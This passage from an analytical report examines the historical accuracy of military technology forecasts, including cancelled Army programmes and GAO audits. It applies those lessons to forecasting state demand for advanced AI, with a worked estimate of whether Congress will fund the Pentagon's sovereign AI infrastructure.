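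Flexibility is also difficult to measure. For suicide bombing, Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as his measure, on the theory that older organisations become rigid. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of security and diplomatic history, argue that this does not match the research his theory draws on, and that size would be a better measure. The dispute matters because forecasters need to identify a flexible organisation before they know whether it has adopted anything.

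### Too much or too little?

Military forecasters tend to overestimate unproven technologies on most questions. Of the seven dates they forecast for their own side's technologies, four were too early and none was clearly too late. On value, overestimates outnumbered underestimates six to two. Forecasts about rivals included both overestimates and underestimates.

The only two clear errors about whether a technology would exist were underestimates, probably because those are the mistakes people remember. An eminent man calling the atomic bomb impossible makes a better story than a panel expecting chips to be designed at the front line. In the review of *STAR 21*, which covered obscure predictions as well as famous ones, overestimates of progress outnumbered underestimates by 27 to 6.

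The forecaster's position makes an even clearer difference. Ten of the 23 forecasts came from people promoting the technology or the programme, and eight of those were overestimates while two were right. Cherwell and Leahy, the two firmest sceptics, both underestimated the new technology, as did the naval officers who still expected battleships to decide the war. The comparison is partly circular, because people become advocates when they expect a lot from something. Even so, a minister who hears only from a programme's managers has reason to suspect that their forecasts are too high.

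Of nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. But a long horizon does much more harm to forecasts of when something will happen than to forecasts of whether it will happen by a given date. Kott and Perconti cite forecasts from a 1981 study of whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years. Thirteen of the forecasts (72 percent) were right, compared with about half expected from guessing.

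A forecast can also look right for years and then turn out wrong. Bush's doubts about long-range missiles held up for a decade, and the drone sceptics had good evidence for about a year. Both might have done better to state which changes would make them wrong, such as lighter bombs or cheaper drones.

### Twenty-two cancelled programmes

Cancelled programmes provide a larger sample than the famous cases, though a less interesting one. A cancellation often means that someone has withdrawn the programme's implied forecast that the technology would be valuable.

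In 2010 the Secretary of the U.S. Army asked a panel of retired generals and former officials to find out why so many programmes were failing. Its report, *Army Strong* (2011), known as the Decker–Wagner review, counted 22 major programmes that the Army cancelled between 1990 and 2010, seven in the first eleven years and 15 in the next ten. From 2004, cancelled programmes took between 35 and 42 percent of the Army's annual development money. Much of that went to Future Combat Systems, but the share was still about a quarter without it. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Army Spent Over $32 Billion On Canceled Programs Since 1995* puts total spending on cancelled programmes since 1995 at $32 billion or more.

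The panel interviewed more than 100 people and found that the Army's official reasons for cancelling programmes were often too general and sometimes contradicted the facts. A few programmes ended because the threat had changed. More often, the Army had set requirements without regard to cost, overestimated how ready the technology was, or skipped early prototypes. It had also been too optimistic about its future budgets, an error unrelated to technology. A former chief executive told the panel that these mistakes were not new.

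These figures are strong evidence that the Army overestimated what it could develop and afford. They are weaker evidence about how well it judged the weapons' value, because most of the weapons never reached a battlefield. A list of cancellations also cannot include underestimates, since ideas the Army wrongly rejected never became programmes.

The Army agreed to carry out 63 of the Decker-Wagner panel's recommendations (Lopez, 2011, *Army to implement 63 Decker-Wagner acquisition recommendations*). One of the panel's main points was that the Army should finish developing a technology before starting full development of a weapon that needs it.

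### Starting before the technology is ready

In 2006 federal auditors at GAO found that research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9 percent over the first full estimates in programmes that began with immature technologies, and by 4.8 percent in those that began with mature ones. In 2007 GAO put the figures at 32.3 and 2.6 percent.

Some of that gap may arise because the most ambitious programmes tend to have immature technology and would be hard to cost whenever they started. In 2019 an exploratory GAO analysis of 17 programmes again found significantly less cost and schedule growth where managers had followed certain practices, including showing that every critical technology worked in nearly final form before development began. With only 17 programmes, the analysis can't separate the effect of waiting for technology to mature from the effect of choosing easier projects.

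The Pentagon still starts some programmes before their technologies are mature. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined a fast track for programmes that are supposed to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes joined it with several immature technologies, some of them only at technology readiness level (TRL) 3 or 4. The F-15EX fighter joined with its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. New engines for the B-52 bomber are now due 14 years after their programme joined.

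The same assessment covers costs and dates for the Pentagon's largest programmes. Reported costs rose in 46 of the 72 programmes with cost data, fell in 16 and did not change in 10. At least one increase was not simply a forecasting error, because the Navy also decided to buy more aircraft carriers. Major programmes are now expected to take more than 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability. GAO thinks even that is optimistic. In the past year, eight of the programmes it examined closely postponed intermediate steps, such as operational tests, without moving their final date.

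Auditors blame much of this on incentives. Programmes must secure funding for future years before anyone understands what they will need, and managers who do not spend it may lose it to another programme. A programme with a cautious forecast may then never get funded, so those that start will tend to have optimistic estimates. This would produce more overestimates than underestimates even if nobody lied.

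A technology's readiness and cost are weak predictors of whether anyone will want it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes the Army's augmented-reality headset, a $1.8 billion programme that began in 2018. Its makers delivered nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, but the headsets did not meet soldiers' needs, so they are going into storage.

### Reasonable bets that lost

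Hindsight can make a sensible gamble look foolish. Suppose a military funds five projects at $1 billion each, and each has a one-in-five chance of producing something worth $10 billion. This is a good investment, because the $5 billion spent will return $10 billion on average. But most of the projects will fail, and there is about a one-in-three chance that all five will. In that case, an auditor would find billions of dollars wasted and no weapon. A service that never cancels a project may be taking too few risks.

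An error in one direction can also do more harm than an error in the other. British officials who prepared for too many casualties wasted some money and burial forms, but preparing for too few could have led to more deaths. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a study for the American defence establishment, argues that a forecast succeeds if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. By that standard, the casualty forecasts did some good by encouraging evacuation, though they may have done harm by influencing diplomacy.

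This defence works best for small, separate bets, and the most expensive failures were neither small nor separate. Future Combat Systems was one huge bet on many technologies at once. Several of the Army's cancelled programmes had skipped the prototypes that would have let them fail before much money had been spent. According to GAO, leading companies review the case for a new product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until they have a design that works.

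In many cases, other people judged the same evidence better at the time. When officials chose a figure of 50 casualties per ton, the Air Staff had its own national average of 16. The Army had already found that a nuclear battlefield would need more troops when Radford proposed using fewer. In November 1945, a month before Bush dismissed the long-range rocket, an advisory committee wrote that missiles should develop along with atomic energy. Computer vision researchers told DARPA that its timetable was too short. In 2000, when the Army was just beginning to plan around light armoured vehicles, O'Hanlon explained why armoured vehicles would not become much lighter.

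Some of the critics who proved right may have been lucky, since almost any forecast has critics. It helps to check whether events bore out their reasons as well as their conclusions. O'Hanlon's reasons hold up, because he had studied the trends in engines and armour. Army intelligence was only partly right. In 1960 it correctly said that the other agencies were ignoring the lack of visible missile sites, but its own forecast was also much too high.

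## What the record implies for forecasting state demand for advanced AI

Strategic demand for AI is how much money, computing power and control states will give up, and how much political risk they will take, to obtain advanced AI for national security. Governments spend according to what they believe a technology is worth, so a wrong forecast can lead to as much spending as a right one. Fear of a missile gap helped elect John F. Kennedy in 1960, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. Predicting how hard states will pursue advanced AI therefore requires predicting what their leaders will believe about it.

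Demand can be strong even among leaders who doubt the technology. To use invented numbers, suppose a government sees a 5 percent chance that AI will decide a contest between great powers in the next ten years, and would pay $10 trillion to avoid losing one. If spending could remove that risk, the government could justify spending up to $500 billion, or $50 billion a year. The result depends heavily on the 5 percent estimate. At 0.5 percent, the limit falls to $5 billion a year. If ten years passed without such a contest, it would still be unclear which estimate had been right.

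In the earlier cases, people promoting a weapon usually overestimated it. Demand for AI may therefore be higher for a time than its military value justifies. But governments have also been slow to want technologies that later mattered, such as GPS in the 1970s.

### Signs of demand

Budgets are the easiest sign of state demand to count. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The money would pay for government-owned computing centres in the United States and abroad, and for computers in containers for units in the field. The sum is about 25 times the Pentagon's AI request for fiscal year 2025, though it covers different things and more than one year. MeriTalk, a news site on government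 technology, puts the whole request for AI and joint command and control at $58.5 billion.

Computing power is a steadier measure of demand than money, because a dollar buys more of it each year. Analysts can try to count the advanced processors a government owns, but they may miss those it rents from a cloud company or buys with a classified budget.

A state can also show demand by seeking control over the companies that build AI. In its dispute with Anthropic, the American government gave up a leading model and accepted a long court fight, neither of which appears in a budget.

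Export limits show what a state will give up to keep a rival behind. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, at a cost to American companies. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Four months later his administration asked for the $46 billion. Anyone looking only at the chip decision would have judged American demand much weaker than the budget request implied.

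### The bomb and the power station

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most direct case for intense state demand. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at every mental task. It also called for long contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

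Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expected advanced AI to be decisive, but they opposed a Manhattan Project to build it. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that if a state came close to building AI far more capable than people, frightened rivals would sabotage the project by hacking or even bombing data centres. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A large national programme would be an obvious target. The paper also recommended keeping advanced chips away from hostile groups. If they are right, state demand could be intense while budgets stay modest, because states would act on it through spying, threats and export limits. Schmidt and Wang both had business interests in AI, and Wang's company sold services to the Pentagon.

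RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr soon replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubted that a state could tell when a rival was close to a decisive lead, or could count on sabotage to stop that rival. If leaders share those doubts, they have less reason to attack a rival's project and more reason to build their own.

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by two other RAND researchers, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, considers several possibilities instead of predicting one outcome: the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", a broad shift in national power, amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability as countries compete. A government that feared a wonder weapon would have reason to start a crash programme like the one that built the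 atomic bomb. A government more worried about amateurs would concentrate on controlling access to AI.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect a slower change. *Engines of Power* (2023) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is useful across the economy but brings benefits only after wide complementary changes. They studied electricity and found that such a technology affects armed forces broadly but late, partly by making civilian industry more productive. Armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry gain most. A government that accepted this argument would spend much of its money on skills, power supplies and industry, and nobody would count that spending as military demand.

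*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, explains why armies may adopt AI unevenly. It describes AI as a way of making predictions cheaply, but a decision also requires good data and judgement, meaning a view of which outcomes matter and how much. Software might predict that a lorry is carrying rockets, but someone still has to decide how much risk to civilians a strike would justify. Wartime data are also poor because major wars are rare and the enemy tries to mislead. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to help more with administration and logistics than with command. So far, the American record fits this fairly well, from the Navy's ship-scheduling software in 1987 to the office tasks that dominate the Pentagon's AI website.

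The disagreement depends largely on whether AI can itself supply what it now lacks. An AI system might clean an army's data or help to redesign its staff work, whereas electricity could not reorganise a factory to make better use of electric motors. If AI can also exercise good judgement, the delays that Ding and Dafoe describe could be much shorter.

American policy in 2026 gave both camps some support. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order requiring rapid adoption of AI across the government, and three days later a memorandum extended the push to every national security agency. But Lackey (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the $87.6 billion emergency budget request of 24 June had no dedicated money for the software these orders called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy".

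Lackey explains that commands usually buy such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which the war with Iran had drained. He works for a company that sells military planning software, and he acknowledges its interest in the funding. Still, his argument is useful because forecasters of demand could easily miss that war may persuade leaders they need AI while using up the money to buy it.

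### Where the historical analogy weakens

States paid for the atomic bomb, the Atlas missile and the aircraft carrier, and nobody would have built them otherwise. Advanced AI is different because companies are building it for civilian customers. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, more than twice the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure. Governments therefore have less say over when the next model arrives, which makes their control over developers a more important sign of demand than it was for earlier weapons.

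Software is also much easier to test. The US Navy could hold a Fleet Problem about once a year, but an intelligence staff can try a new model every morning on reports it already understands. Officials should therefore discover some overestimates sooner than Hitler did with the V-2. Daily use is a weaker test of anything that depends on an enemy's response, because it does not involve an enemy trying to defeat the model.

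Cyber and intelligence work goes on in peacetime, so AI can prove useful there without a war. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 had already affected government security plans by the time the public heard of them. But agencies keep most such results secret, so officials may have good evidence of AI's value while outside forecasters have almost none. This was seldom true of tanks or bombers once a war had begun.

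AI also improves faster than governments buy it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

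At that rate, the horizon would grow about 26-fold in the 17 months between the Pentagon's request of April 2026 and the end of the fiscal year it covers. The Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. A military that buys AI in the same way will specify a product that is obsolete long before delivery. The trend can't sensibly be extended over the full 12 years, since that would give 40 doublings, or a trillionfold increase.

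### AI forecasts that were too low

Military forecasters have usually expected too much of new technology, but people forecasting AI have recently expected too little. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and the developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

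The table compares some of his examples with two from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which examined a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, and Cybench tests hacking skills.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
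| Todd: FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Survey median: FrontierMath score | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Survey median: Cybench score | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |

Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were close on most tests. The large underestimate was on hacking, which intelligence agencies care about more than most of the other skills tested. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and striking misses are more likely to come to mind.

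Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of about 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in March she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is well inside her original range, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

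Nearly all these forecasts concern what AI can do, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Todd notes that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Ding and Dafoe would expect this gap between what AI can do and its effects.

METR's results on less checkable tasks also support Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that judgement is harder to automate than prediction. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small experiments on models that are improving quickly.

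The failure of Future Combat Systems is therefore not enough reason to expect that AI will disappoint. The military record justifies scepticism about claims that AI will soon win wars, or that armed forces will adopt it on schedule. It gives much less reason to doubt that models will soon do harder tasks. Recent forecasts of that kind of progress have more often been too cautious.

### A worked forecast

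A forecast of "strong demand" is too vague to score. A better question, as of 5 December 2026, is whether Congress will enact at least $5 billion for the Pentagon's sovereign AI infrastructure by 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. For the money to count, the law or its official funding tables must assign it to that purpose.

All $46 billion is part of a one-time request for $350 billion. The administration wanted Congress to pass it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill without the usual 60 votes. Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June (Novelly, *'A terrible risk'*, 2026). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which makes reconciliation unlikely, according to *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, then said a $350 billion bill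 was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

The regular defence budget is the most likely source of the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its November draft, says the bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into that budget. That is about 20 percent of the request, a reasonable first base rate. At that rate, $46 billion would yield about $9 billion, comfortably above the threshold.

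But the committee treated different parts of the request very differently:

| Part of the one-time request | Requested | Senate draft | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts for munitions | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54% |
| The Pentagon's drone group | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

AI infrastructure has more in common with the drones than with the munitions. The drone group absorbed Replicator in late 2025, according to Defense One (2026), and had a budget of $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the proposed increase appears to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office. Congress could see from the war with Iran that missiles were running short, but it had no comparable evidence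 of a shortage of government-owned AI processors.

The committee's figures also limit how much its draft can include for AI infrastructure. The three items in the table, plus $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters, come to about $59 billion of the $69 billion. That leaves roughly $10 billion for the other one-time requests, which total about $220 billion. If the committee divided the $10 billion in proportion to those requests, AI infrastructure would receive about $2 billion.

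Several other factors raise or lower the estimate. The president's June orders and the recent discoveries in cryptography could persuade Congress to add money in the final bargaining. But McDougall reports that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee has talked of capping defence spending at $1 trillion, below the Senate's figure of nearly $1.1 trillion. The House's spending bill calls for scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Congress might also fail to pass a full budget and rely on stopgap funding all year, as it did in fiscal year 2025.

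The next table combines these possibilities. Its percentages are illustrative judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| What Congress does | Chance | Chance of at least $5 billion in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a regular defence budget | 70% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Relies on stopgap funding all year | 25% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Passes a large one-time bill | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
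| Total | 100% | | About 22% |

The 25 percent in the first row is the least certain input. Lowering it to 10 percent reduces the total to about 12 percent, and raising it to 40 percent increases the total to about 33 percent. A fair forecast is therefore 22 percent, with a range from 12 to 33 percent.

If Congress provides less than $5 billion, that won't mean the American government has little interest in advanced AI. The administration asked for more than nine times that amount, and it may rent computing power. Congress may also object to how the administration asked for the money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only about half of an earlier package of one-time defence money a year after Congress passed it. Forecasting total demand would require similar questions about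 processors, export licences and legal powers over developers.

### Keeping score

A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but a few hundred can show whether someone is consistently too optimistic. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 22 percent scores 0.05 if the answer is no and 0.61 if it is yes. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

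The US Army would have trouble using such scores. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) found "no substantive evidence of integration" between the Army's research and its studies of future war. It describes one programme that develops ideas for the Army of 2040 and another that holds quarterly events on the science involved. The two belong to separate organisations, usually work at different levels of secrecy and admit only Army personnel. Army scientists cannot easily get the reports. A third effort, the Mad Scientist Initiative, publishes openly and invites outsiders, but has no process for turning its ideas into equipment.

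Many of the Army's speakers seemed to regard wargaming as their most important forecasting tool. The committee objected that a wargame can only show how forces might respond to a scenario someone has already forecast. The Navy used its games at Newport to explore carriers in this way, but could not use them to predict radar.

The Army is merging the two commands that run these programmes, and the committee saw this as a chance to connect the programmes. It recommended sharing reports, giving senior scientists a larger role, feeding promising ideas into research budgets and tracking what happens to those ideas. These reforms are sensible, but none of the chapter's four recommendations is to check whether the Army's earlier forecasts came true.

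Other agencies have shown limited interest in forecasts. Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta interviewed staff at organisations including the CIA and the Air Force's research office for *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (2016). The staff wanted help keeping up with existing technology more than they wanted predictions, and they distrusted automated tools. But they were interested in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability.

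Forecasting tournaments can bring together people with different skills. In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked for four months on questions about catastrophic risks (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Superforecasters should not be left to forecast AI alone, since Todd's results show that they underestimated it more than the experts did. A tournament on military AI would also need officers who know how slowly their services change. It should have separate questions about what AI will be able to do, what governments will buy and what difference the purchases will make.

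Forecasters also need a disciplined way to choose analogies. People who expect intense demand tend to compare AI with the atomic bomb, while sceptics prefer electricity. The National Academies describe one method in their 2010 study of forecasting. At least five experts list as many similar cases as they can before considering how close each one is. They then rate the similarities and record how each case turned out, and an administrator applies a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. This prevents any expert from simply picking the case that suits a conclusion, though the experts could still share a bias.

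The people who commission a forecast also need to know what it is for. Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, defend *STAR 21* as useful despite its errors, partly because it made the Army's requests for research money more credible. That benefits a laboratory, but also gives it a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts. Lyons and his colleagues warn that committee members may promote their own fields, and recommend including people with broad experience. Having someone outside the programme score the forecasts would also help.

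Even good forecasts will leave a wide range of possible outcomes, so governments will still need hedges of the kind Rosen recommended. For AI, these could include short contracts with several suppliers and small trials that a commander can stop. Clean, accessible data would be useful whichever company's model turned out best. Processors are a riskier hedge because newer ones quickly outperform them, and a government that bought $46 billion worth at once would be betting heavily on how soon it could use them.
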